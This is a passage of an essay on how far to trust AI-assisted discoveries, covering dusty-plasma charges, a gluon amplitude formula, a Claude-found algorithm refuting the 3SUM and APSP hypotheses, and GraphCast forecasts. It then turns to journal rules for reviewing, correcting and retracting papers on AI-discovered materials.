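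Theorists commonly make two assumptions about such particles. The first concerns charge. Spheres at the same height should reach the same voltage, which makes charge proportional to diameter. Mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, so charge *q* should follow mass *m* as

*q* ∝ *m*^(1/3).

The other assumption is that the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion between two particles, depends on the plasma and not on the particles.

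The team built Newton's second law into the model. One network estimated the forces between particles, another the force from the surroundings, and a third the drag from the gas. Together they had to reproduce each particle's horizontal acceleration. The model explained more than 99% of the variation in acceleration in data kept back from training.

That score measures only the sum of the three terms, so the networks could have divided the forces wrongly and still scored well. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each particle's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the interactions, and the two estimates agreed. They also applied the method to simulated particles that obeyed the usual charge rule, and it recovered the rule. This second check is calibration with a surrogate signal, which is how Weber's critics answered the experimenters' regress.

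In the real plasma, the exponent relating a particle's charge to its mass ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with the theoretical value of 1/3. Doubling a sphere's diameter makes it eight times as heavy, so its charge should double if the exponent is 1/3. With an exponent of 0.80, its charge would be 5.3 times as large. The screening length was greater for larger particles and varied by almost a factor of three.

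The screening result is the less surprising of the two. The formula the team fitted is a simplification that fails here. It describes two bare charges, but each sphere has a wake of positive ions beneath it, and the fitted length partly reflects that wake. An earlier experiment had also reported longer screening lengths for larger particles.

Yu and colleagues can't explain the charges. Collisions between ions and gas atoms should push the exponent below 1/3, but in most of the experiments it was above 1/3. The exponent also rose with gas pressure, but the five experiments covered only three pressures (0.75, 1.00 and 1.20 pascals) and differed in other ways too. Another laboratory needs to repeat the measurement over a wider range of pressures, preferably with a way of measuring charge that doesn't use a neural network.

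### A gluon amplitude that should have been zero

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists work out how likely a particular collision is by calculating a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how it spins relative to its direction of travel. According to textbooks, if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the approximation that leaves out diagrams with closed loops.

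The usual argument that the amplitude is zero counts polarization vectors and momenta. Each of the *n* gluons contributes one polarization vector, and every term in the amplitude must pair each vector either with another vector or with a momentum. Physicists can choose the vectors so that any two of them give zero when paired. A nonzero term would then have to pair every vector with its own momentum, but a term contains at most *n* − 2 momenta. Some vectors must therefore pair with each other, which makes every term zero.

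In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found the gap in this argument. Choosing the vectors that way requires dividing by quantities that describe how the gluons' momenta are aligned. In an arrangement the team calls half-collinear, those quantities are all zero, so the choice is impossible there. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero in this arrangement, and the new work extends this to any number of gluons.

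The doubts about the textbook argument came from people. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that three of the physicists already thought the amplitude could exist, and that one of them, Alfredo Guevara, had worked out an extremely complicated expression for it. What they lacked was a simple formula. For four gluons the core of the answer is short:

½(*ab* + *cd*),

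where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each +1 or −1, so the result can only be −1, 0 or 1. For six gluons it already has 32 terms.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the company's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the hand-calculated expressions for a special case, in which the negative-helicity gluon decays into all the others. It then found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of the model reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists checked by hand that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones, and that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy falls to zero.

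Other physicists have since built on the result. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still derives the textbook zero but adds the half-collinear exception.

No particle detector will detect the effect, because the half-collinear arrangement requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) notes that these amplitudes vanish identically in ordinary spacetime. The result could still matter to theorists. In a simplified version of the gluon theory, the classical equations have a rich set of solutions, but almost all the tree diagrams that should reproduce them seemed to be zero. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the new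 amplitudes may resolve this puzzle.

### Two hardness hypotheses refuted

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A standard method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, computer scientists hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

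The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses are both false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered.

The difference has no practical value yet. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², and this comparison leaves out the new algorithm's enormous overheads. Even without them, halving the work would take a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, a 377-digit figure. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, however small.

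The proof combines a new algorithm with older results called reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to solve A using any method that solves B. If A seems hard, the reduction is evidence that B is hard too, and computer scientists had used reductions from 3SUM and APSP in this way for years. A reduction also turns a fast method for B into a fast method for A. 3SUM and APSP both reduce to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers.

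Fast multiplication methods normally calculate every entry, which takes too long here. Claude started from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones, and skipped the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries. This wouldn't work well with most methods, but Coppersmith's uses an algebraic identity in which the wanted entries share many of their branches, so most of the tree can be skipped. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other identities and failed.

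An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on a related hardness assumption, not to refute anything. The model found the algorithm instead, in a session with no human input. Anthropic shared it in September 2026 with the two computer scientists, who simplified and strengthened it and derived further results. Anthropic then used a model to verify the main theorems, and the earlier results they rely on, in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof.

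The refutation affects many problems besides 3SUM and APSP. The reductions between problems are still correct, so every problem equivalent to either of these two now has a faster algorithm. Other problems are only known to be at least as hard, such as deciding whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line. Nobody has a faster algorithm for these, but the main evidence that none exists is gone.

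Some related hypotheses are unaffected, including the hypothesis that the general logical satisfiability problem (SAT) needs close to 2ⁿ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that researchers had already found much faster methods for 3SUM and APSP, but not for SAT, in more powerful theoretical models of computation. With hindsight, this was a reason to trust the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses less. Belief in them, as in Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, depended heavily on the failure of earlier searches.

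### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long held that day-to-day weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks. The usual explanation is the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors in small-scale motions grow very fast and spread to larger ones. Each further improvement in the accuracy of the initial measurements therefore extends the forecast by less.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020. They then compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. After ten days the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and every one improved by at least 77%. A smaller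 set of forecasts, adjusted to match 32 days of weather, kept some skill for 33 days.

The method requires data on the later weather, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim say so clearly, and claim only that starting states with this much skill exist. They also measure predictability differently from most earlier researchers, who ask how soon two almost identical starting states lead to unrelated weather. There may be a starting state that fits the measurements and leads to an accurate 30-day forecast, but that nobody could pick out in advance.

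GraphCast's input contains roughly ten million adjustable numbers, which gives the method a lot of freedom to find such states. But that is only 1.6% of the size of the 32-day record it had to match, and the adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in the starting data, so the method can't simply have stored the answer. Still, the 33 days of skill extend only one day past the period it was fitted to. Forecasts fitted to 14 days stayed better than the unadjusted ones until about day 30. They were still close to the real weather at day 14, though, so one would expect them to remain skillful after that for about as long as an ordinary forecast does, even if the two-week limit is right.

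Vonich and Hakim also tested the adjusted starting states in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustment therefore corrects the starting data, but much of it probably compensates for GraphCast's own mistakes. Pangu-Weather also couldn't use all of the adjusted information, which may explain part of the difference.

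The main objection is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of the same design on versions of its data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on all the data, but small errors in their forecasts grew about eight times too slowly. Training on the complete data produced something like the butterfly effect.

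The team also trained models to run the weather backwards. One model could reconstruct past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible in a system with friction because small errors grow rapidly when the calculation is reversed. A model that can do this has learned a smoother and more predictable system than the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another run of GraphCast. They think the simplest explanation is that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large weather systems, so a model can forecast those systems without reproducing the butterfly effect. That might be right, but their experiment can't establish it. A better test would use the adjusted states in a physics-based model detailed enough to produce the butterfly effect. If that model's forecasts of large weather systems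 stayed accurate for 30 days, that would be strong evidence against the two-week limit. For now, the limit still holds in practice because nobody can find these starting states in time to make a forecast.

### How conclusive the checks are

| Result | Best check so far | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and APSP | A proof checked by computer | The formal statement might not match the intended problem, which experts can check by reading it |
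| Gluon amplitudes | A proof, plus hand calculations | Very little in the formula; its importance for physics is uncertain |
| Charges in dusty plasma | Two estimates of mass, and a test on simulated particles | A fault common to all five experiments |
| Weather beyond two weeks | Partial success in a second AI model | GraphCast may be easier to predict than the atmosphere |

A correct proof settles its theorem, so a second proof adds little certainty. The proof doesn't settle broader claims that people attach to the theorem. For example, the gluon formula doesn't describe collisions in an accelerator, and the lower exponents don't mean that route-planning software will get faster.

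A measurement never becomes certain in this way. The Emory team's checks make a fault in the analysis less likely, but both mass estimates depend on the same particle tracks. If the plasma differed from what the team assumed, more data from the same chamber could repeat the mistake. The evidence for quasicrystals became convincing because other groups found the same symmetry in different alloys and with X-rays as well as electrons.

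When a result comes from a simulation, it helps to ask how likely that result would be if the accepted view were right. If the two-week limit holds for the atmosphere, GraphCast would still lack the butterfly effect and the method would still use the later weather, so the method might well find starting states that seem to beat the limit. The likelihood ratio is then not far above 1, however many starting times the researchers try. Running the test in Pangu-Weather was worthwhile because success there was less certain in advance, but that model also lacks the butterfly effect.

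### Accepting a result that nobody can explain

Suppose that other laboratories confirm the charges in dusty plasma and theorists still have no explanation. Should physicists accept them?

Part of the worry is that neural networks are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow in detail how they reach an output. The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that this matters less than it seems, because discovering a claim is separate from justifying it. One of Duede's examples is a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians. A neural network showed that some properties of knots could predict another, which led the mathematicians to a conjecture and eventually to a theorem whose proof doesn't depend on the network.

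The gluon and 3SUM results fit this account well. Nobody needs to know why Claude tried Coppersmith's method, because anyone with the training can follow the finished argument.

Duede's separation gives less reassurance about the other two cases. Without the neural networks, the Emory physicists would have particle tracks but no charges, and Vonich and Hakim would have no experiment. In both cases, the model's output is part of the justification. This needn't undermine the results, since scientists rely on many instruments that few of them could fully explain. But they have to test such a model as they would an instrument, on cases where they already know the answer. The Emory team did this with simulated particles. GraphCast has a good record for forecasts of up to about ten days, but that is a poor test of whether it can show how errors grow over thirty.

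Colombo argues that physics aims to explain and that accurate prediction can displace understanding, so a well-calibrated instrument would not satisfy him. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he wants the steps from data to theory to be clear enough for others to reconstruct. He also doubts that a neural network gains any insight from having physical laws built into it, as the Emory team's did, since the laws may only steer it towards answers that fit.

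Colombo's argument is strongest as a warning about reliability. A model that predicts well without capturing the mechanism may fail when conditions change, and nobody will know in advance where. The weather models that run backwards are a good example. He goes too far in saying that AI can refine theoretical ideas but can't generate them on its own. Claude found the central idea of the 3SUM proof without human input, and the result meets Carnap's standard better than most of physics does, although it is mathematics and not a theory of nature.

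Requiring an explanation before accepting that something happens is too strict. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, and physicists had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957. Crystallographers accepted quasicrystals long before anyone worked out in detail where the atoms are, as researchers did for one alloy in 2007. Waiting for these explanations would have meant denying well-confirmed facts for decades and discouraging the people who eventually explained them.

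An explanation makes a surprising claim easier to believe. Levine and Steinhardt's theory showed that Shechtman's pattern was possible, which raised its prior probability before anyone had grown a large quasicrystal. An unexplained result has a lower prior probability and needs more independent evidence, but a finite amount is enough.

Without an explanation, it's also hard to know where else a result applies. If other laboratories confirm the Emory charges, physicists should accept them for similar spheres at pressures near one pascal. They would have little basis for applying the same exponents to Saturn's rings, and could reasonably keep using the old rule wherever experiments support it. The same approach suits AI weather models. Meteorologists can check ten-day forecasts against the weather that follows, so they can rely on them without fully understanding the model. They can't yet check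 a projection of the climate in 2080, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the physics missing from the training data may matter most in such projections.

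## Rules for publishing, reviewing and correcting AI discoveries

Editors and referees usually judge a paper before anyone has replicated its result. They decide which checks the authors must do before publication and what the authors may call the result. Scientists disagree about whether these requirements should be stricter, looser or the same when an AI system did much of the work.

### The same standard for everyone

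Juelsholt, whose reanalysis found that MatterGen's "novel" oxide had a known structure, wants every published crystal structure to meet the same standard of physical and chemical plausibility, whether a person or a robot made the compound or somebody found it in nature. The main argument for this view is that a claim about a powder depends on evidence from the powder, such as a missing diffraction peak, regardless of who chose the recipe. A single standard also means journals don't have to decide which papers count as AI work, which is hard when so many materials searches use a neural network at some stage.

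Famous authors should not be exempt either. In 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, without the program's code. Critics quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) argued that journals should ensure published science is reproducible "regardless of who the authors are".

The MatterGen case supports this view, because the ordinary standard of review would have been enough if the referees had applied it. Juelsholt calls a thorough inspection of the refined parameters an essential part of reviewing any paper with a crystal structure, and such an inspection would have caught the motionless atoms in Microsoft's fit.

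It is less clear how the ordinary standard applies to a long list of predictions. Juelsholt concludes that a person must inspect every compound a model like MatterGen proposes. Inspecting GNoME's 381,000 stable structures at ten minutes each would take 63,500 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Nobody inspected the Materials Project's hypothetical crystals that way, so this requirement is stricter than the one computed databases have had to meet.

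### A stricter standard for AI

Those who would hold AI discoveries to a higher standard point first to volume. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), and referees have not sped up to match. Their second worry is opacity. Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* warns that nobody can see how or why deep learning systems make their decisions, which makes it hard to know whether to trust the results. Their third worry is that faulty software can repeat an error across every diffraction pattern of the same kind, whereas a chemist who misreads one pattern makes one mistake.

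The third problem makes the first one easier to manage, because a referee can find a repeated error by checking a few cases. Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of order in 24 of the 36 A-Lab syntheses they tabulated. If a referee had picked three of the 36 at random, the chance that all three came from the other 12 would have been

12/36 × 11/35 × 10/34 ≈ 3%.

A referee who knew to look for evidence of order would therefore have had about a 97% chance of noticing the problem. Spot checks are much less likely to catch occasional mistakes. If only four of the 36 syntheses had been faulty, three random checks would have missed all four about 69% of the time.

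A neural network's opacity matters mainly when the network is the measuring instrument, as in the dusty-plasma experiment. The A-Lab's critics didn't need to know how its neural network worked, because they had the X-ray patterns. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) cites the A-Lab controversy as evidence that physical experiments can still be misinterpreted. This is equally true of work done without AI, such as LK-99, which people made and misread on their own.

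A stricter standard for AI could also delay sound results. Claude found the faster 3SUM algorithm, and Lean has checked the main theorems behind it. Demanding further proof because the algorithm came from an AI would add nothing. A stricter standard would also give authors a reason to play down their use of AI, which would make shared errors harder to trace.

A requirement on the procedure seems worth keeping. Canty, Bennett and colleagues say in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that any self-driving laboratory needs routine testing and quality control, as well as benchmarks and control experiments specific to each study of new materials. As part of this, a laboratory that identifies crystals automatically should publish its software's false-positive rate on known and disordered compounds, and so should a human team that uses the same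 software.

### A lighter standard for lists of candidates

The argument for leniency is that a prediction is only a lead. If journals required a synthesis for every predicted crystal, nearly all the predictions would stay unpublished. The Florida chemists who made TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si chose them from public databases of mostly untested structures. Publishing untested predictions lets chemists find the good leads, though they might lose a few days on a bad one.

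This argument holds as long as people treat the entries as leads. DeepMind titled its announcement "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning". 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* contrasted that title with a statement by researchers who had examined part of the list and had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" in it. A misleading label also causes trouble in databases, because the next model can be trained on an ordered structure that doesn't exist.

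Anyone who publishes a long list of AI-discovered materials should at least run the checks that a computer can apply to every entry. The fingerprinting method in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* takes about 12 milliseconds per structure on a desktop computer, so fingerprinting all 384,870 entries in GNoME's database would take about 80 minutes. Comparing the fingerprints would then reveal the exact duplicates.

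Much of the disagreement disappears once authors use different words for predictions, syntheses and discoveries. Juelsholt objects to calling a known structure new, but doesn't ask anyone to make a compound before publishing a prediction. Cheetham and Seshadri were content to call GNoME's output a list of proposed compounds. One can consistently support lenient rules for predictions and demanding rules for syntheses. The remaining dispute is over how much checking a list needs before its release. The automated checks are easy to run, which is a good reason to require them.

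### What existing rules cover

Chemistry journals commonly require evidence of a new compound's composition and purity. For a crystal structure, many also require a crystallographic information file, which lists the repeating cell and the atomic positions, and a report from checkCIF. This free program from the International Union of Crystallography checks the file for missing information, inconsistencies and implausible values.

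Such programs catch many kinds of error, but Raymond and Girolami point out in *Pathological crystal structures* that only someone who knows both crystallography and chemistry can detect others. For example, a file describing the A-Lab's Ba₂ZrSnO₆ could be perfectly consistent even if the powder was a mixture of four known phases.

Journals have no rule for deciding what counts as new, and drug patents raise similar arguments. In *Peak Fiction*, Rolquin, Shams and Faley measured the same commercially available sample with different preparations and sample holders, and found that the diffraction peaks changed. They conclude that peaks alone shouldn't count as proof of novelty.

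Databases can warn users about doubtful entries. In 2022 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre put expressions of concern on 992 structures linked to a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers (Retraction Watch, *Crystallography database flags nearly 1000 structures linked to a paper mill*, 2022). Johnson and colleagues explain that if a journal retracts an article for any reason, the centre keeps the publication record but removes the atomic coordinates. Removing the coordinates protects people who train models on the database better than a written warning does, because a program that downloads only coordinates would miss the warning.

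No journal or funder appears to have adopted rules specifically for autonomous laboratories. The guidance so far consists of proposals, such as a paper by Canty and colleagues and a community roadmap, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026). Canty and colleagues suggest that a consortium of large shared facilities could write testing protocols, but warn that researchers might find fixed protocols limiting. That risk seems acceptable for identifying known samples, where the right answer doesn't depend on the research question.

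### Matching the wording to the evidence

*The Calibration Turn* argues for "evidence-licensed claims", meaning that the evidence should determine how strong a claim the authors may make. Applied to crystals, that could look like this:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Permitted wording | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stable | Distance from a named and dated hull; estimated probability of disorder | "Predicted to be stable if ordered" | Proposal: filters from Di Gianluca and colleagues |
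| Made | Composition and a checked structure file; plausible refined parameters; comparison with known phases and the disordered version | "Made in the predicted structure", or "made, order undetermined" | Existing rules: composition, structure file and checkCIF at many journals. Proposals: inspection of parameters (Juelsholt), comparison with known phases (Leeman and colleagues) |
| New | Search of databases and literature, including disordered relatives | "Not previously reported, to our knowledge", or "a new composition in a known series" | Proposals: automated duplicate search (Widdowson and Kurlin), inspection by a person (Juelsholt) |
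| Useful | A property measured on an identified sample and compared with existing materials | The measured value; "predicted to be useful" if only calculated | Proposal: based on Cheetham and Seshadri's condition |
| Contradicts theory | The law or assumption in question; an independent measurement by another method, or a checked proof | "Unexplained anomaly" before that evidence exists, "conflicts with" afterwards | Custom: CERN asked for independent measurements of the neutrinos |

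In *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, Widdowson and Kurlin propose the automated search, which would check for duplicates before anyone claims that a material is novel. The wording in the third column is a suggestion, and no journal requires it.

A compound doesn't have to meet the requirements in the rows in order. LK-99, for example, would have needed the evidence in the last row whether or not anyone had reported the compound before.

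A weakness of such a scheme is that journals don't control press releases, but they do control the titles and abstracts that reporters read and companies quote. "2.2 million structures below the hull of earlier databases" would have accurately described GNoME's result and been much harder to present as 800 years' worth of knowledge.

### Correcting the A-Lab paper

*Nature* corrected the A-Lab's paper on 19 January 2026, nearly 26 months after publishing it, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous discovery. The critics had described the problems in a detailed preprint in January 2024, about two years before the correction. In the correction by Szymanski and colleagues, *Nature* thanks the correspondents who raised the issues.

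The critics could do this work only because they had data. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the A-Lab's measurements from published plots. Juelsholt could find Microsoft's mistake more easily because the company had put MatterGen's diffraction pattern and the input file for its fit on a public website. Journals should require the same files from everyone, so that mistakes by less open teams come to light too.

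Readers also need a warning while an investigation is under way. *Nature* gave one in September 2023 for a paper in which Google researchers claimed that AI could design computer chips in hours and beat human experts. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), the journal added an editor's note that the performance claims were in question and under investigation, and a day later withdrew a commentary that had praised the results. Such a note doesn't decide the outcome of an investigation, and in this case *Nature* published an addendum to the paper in 2024.

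Some investigations never finish. Kurlin says that journals retracted nothing for two of the five suspicious pairs of crystals his group reported in 2021, because the authors ignored the journals' requests. Authors shouldn't be able to protect a paper by not replying, and the journal can at least attach a permanent warning if they don't answer by a fixed date.

### Correction or retraction

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, recommends a correction when a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is misleading, especially through honest error. It recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether from misconduct or a major mistake.

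In practice, retraction suggests misconduct, so researchers who made an honest mistake have good reason to resist it. *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science* (Price, 2025) excerpts a *Nature* article which reports that journals have retracted about 0.2% of the articles published in 2022, and that the vast majority of retractions are for dishonesty or fraud.

Journals sometimes retract papers because the evidence is too weak. *Nature* retracted a 2022 paper on a new type of brain cell after post-publication review cast doubt on what the notice called "a key novel conclusion". One author told The Transmitter that the dispute was within the norms of scholarship and didn't justify retraction (*Nature retracts paper on novel brain cell type against authors' wishes*). In 2025 *Science* retracted its 2010 paper about a bacterium that supposedly used arsenic in place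 of phosphorus. Its authors still defend their data, according to *Controversial 'arsenic life' paper retracted after 15 years* (Wolf, 2025).

A practical test is whether the paper would still deserve publication without the disputed claims. MatterGen passes easily, because the paper is mainly about a generative model and the tantalum–chromium oxide was one demonstration. Correcting the composition and the claim of novelty would be enough.

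The A-Lab's paper is a harder case. Its title and its count of successes both had to change, and it is hard to call those a small part of the paper. But a correction is defensible because the laboratory did run hundreds of syntheses with little human help, which would be worth publishing even if none of the products were new. Some medical journals have a better option for such cases. They retract the original and republish a corrected version, so readers can't mistake the old claim for the current one and the valid work stays published.

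### The calls to retract the GNoME paper

By December 2025 the GNoME paper had about 1,000 citations and faced calls for retraction, according to Chawla's feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Critics said many of the supposedly novel crystals were duplicates. The database contains exact duplicates, and Kurlin's group estimated that more than 10% of the stable structures may be near-duplicates of existing crystals, with an atom or two replaced. Kurlin argues that this undermines the claim of novelty.

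*Nature* doesn't appear to have acted on the calls. In 2024, a DeepMind spokesperson responded to Cheetham and Seshadri's earlier critique by telling The Register that the company stood by "all claims" in the paper, Silicon Republic reports.

Duplicates alone don't justify retraction. Removing the few exact copies and a further 10% of the list as near-duplicates would still leave more than 340,000 structures.

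Disorder is a bigger threat to the headline claim. DeepMind started from about 48,000 crystals that earlier work had identified as stable and added 381,000, making the total almost nine times the original number. If 80% of the additions are actually disordered, as Jakob and colleagues' network suggests, about 76,000 remain and the total is about 2.6 times the original number. That would be a considerable achievement, but not the order-of-magnitude expansion the paper claimed. The true figure is uncertain, and some of the original 48,000 may be disordered too.

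Even so, the paper's main calculations concern ordered crystals at absolute zero, and nobody has shown them to be generally wrong. On present evidence, the best remedy is a correction that describes the structures as predictions, removes the duplicates and explains how exact copies got through the simulations. The paper should be retracted if the explanation shows that DeepMind did not calculate a large share of the structures as described.

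### A welcome result with no data to check

Results that contradict expectations at least attract critics. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, about a large company that had supposedly given an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists. According to the preprint, the tool increased the number of materials they discovered by 44% and raised the productivity of the top tenth by 81%.

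The preprint matched what many people hoped or expected AI would do. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes enthusiastic coverage in *The Atlantic*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the news section of *Nature*. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn.

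The preprint didn't name the company, and outsiders had no records to examine, so nobody could check its "discovered" materials as chemists had checked the A-Lab's 41 compounds. A journal would reasonably refuse to accept a new crystal without a diffraction pattern, and a claim about a thousand scientists needs equivalent evidence. If the company's records are confidential, an editor can ask the company to confirm that the experiment took place and have an independent analyst inspect the data. Both steps are necessary whether the reported effect is a 44% increase or a 44% decrease.

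### Who pays for checking

Producing a claim has become very cheap. In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist could produce a paper for less than $15. The program proposes ideas, runs computer experiments and writes up the results. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai*, a book that recounts this report, uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between the falling cost of producing claims and the cost of verifying them, which remains high.

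At present, funders with no connection to the original project often pay for the checks. The Carlsberg and Humboldt foundations funded Juelsholt's research positions through fellowships, so they in effect paid to check Microsoft's claim. Checking also earns less recognition. A team that announces thousands of materials gets headlines and citations, while a chemist who spends months showing that one of them was already known gets a paper that few people will read.

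It would be fairer for producers to pay for the checks whose cost grows with the number of claims, such as searching for duplicates and estimating disorder. They can automate these checks, and they decide how long the list is. Laboratory tests are more expensive, but a random sample of about 40 compounds is informative for a list of almost any length. A company that advertises hundreds of thousands of materials can afford to test that many. Somebody else should draw the sample and choose the laboratories, because the company could choose easy targets.

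A rule like this would be hard on a university group that publishes 500 candidates, because the group would need to run nearly as many tests as DeepMind. Public funders could pay for these tests, or such groups could publish their lists labeled "untested" and leave the synthesis to others. A company that doesn't want to pay for tests should also be able to use the label, as long as the label appears in its press release too.
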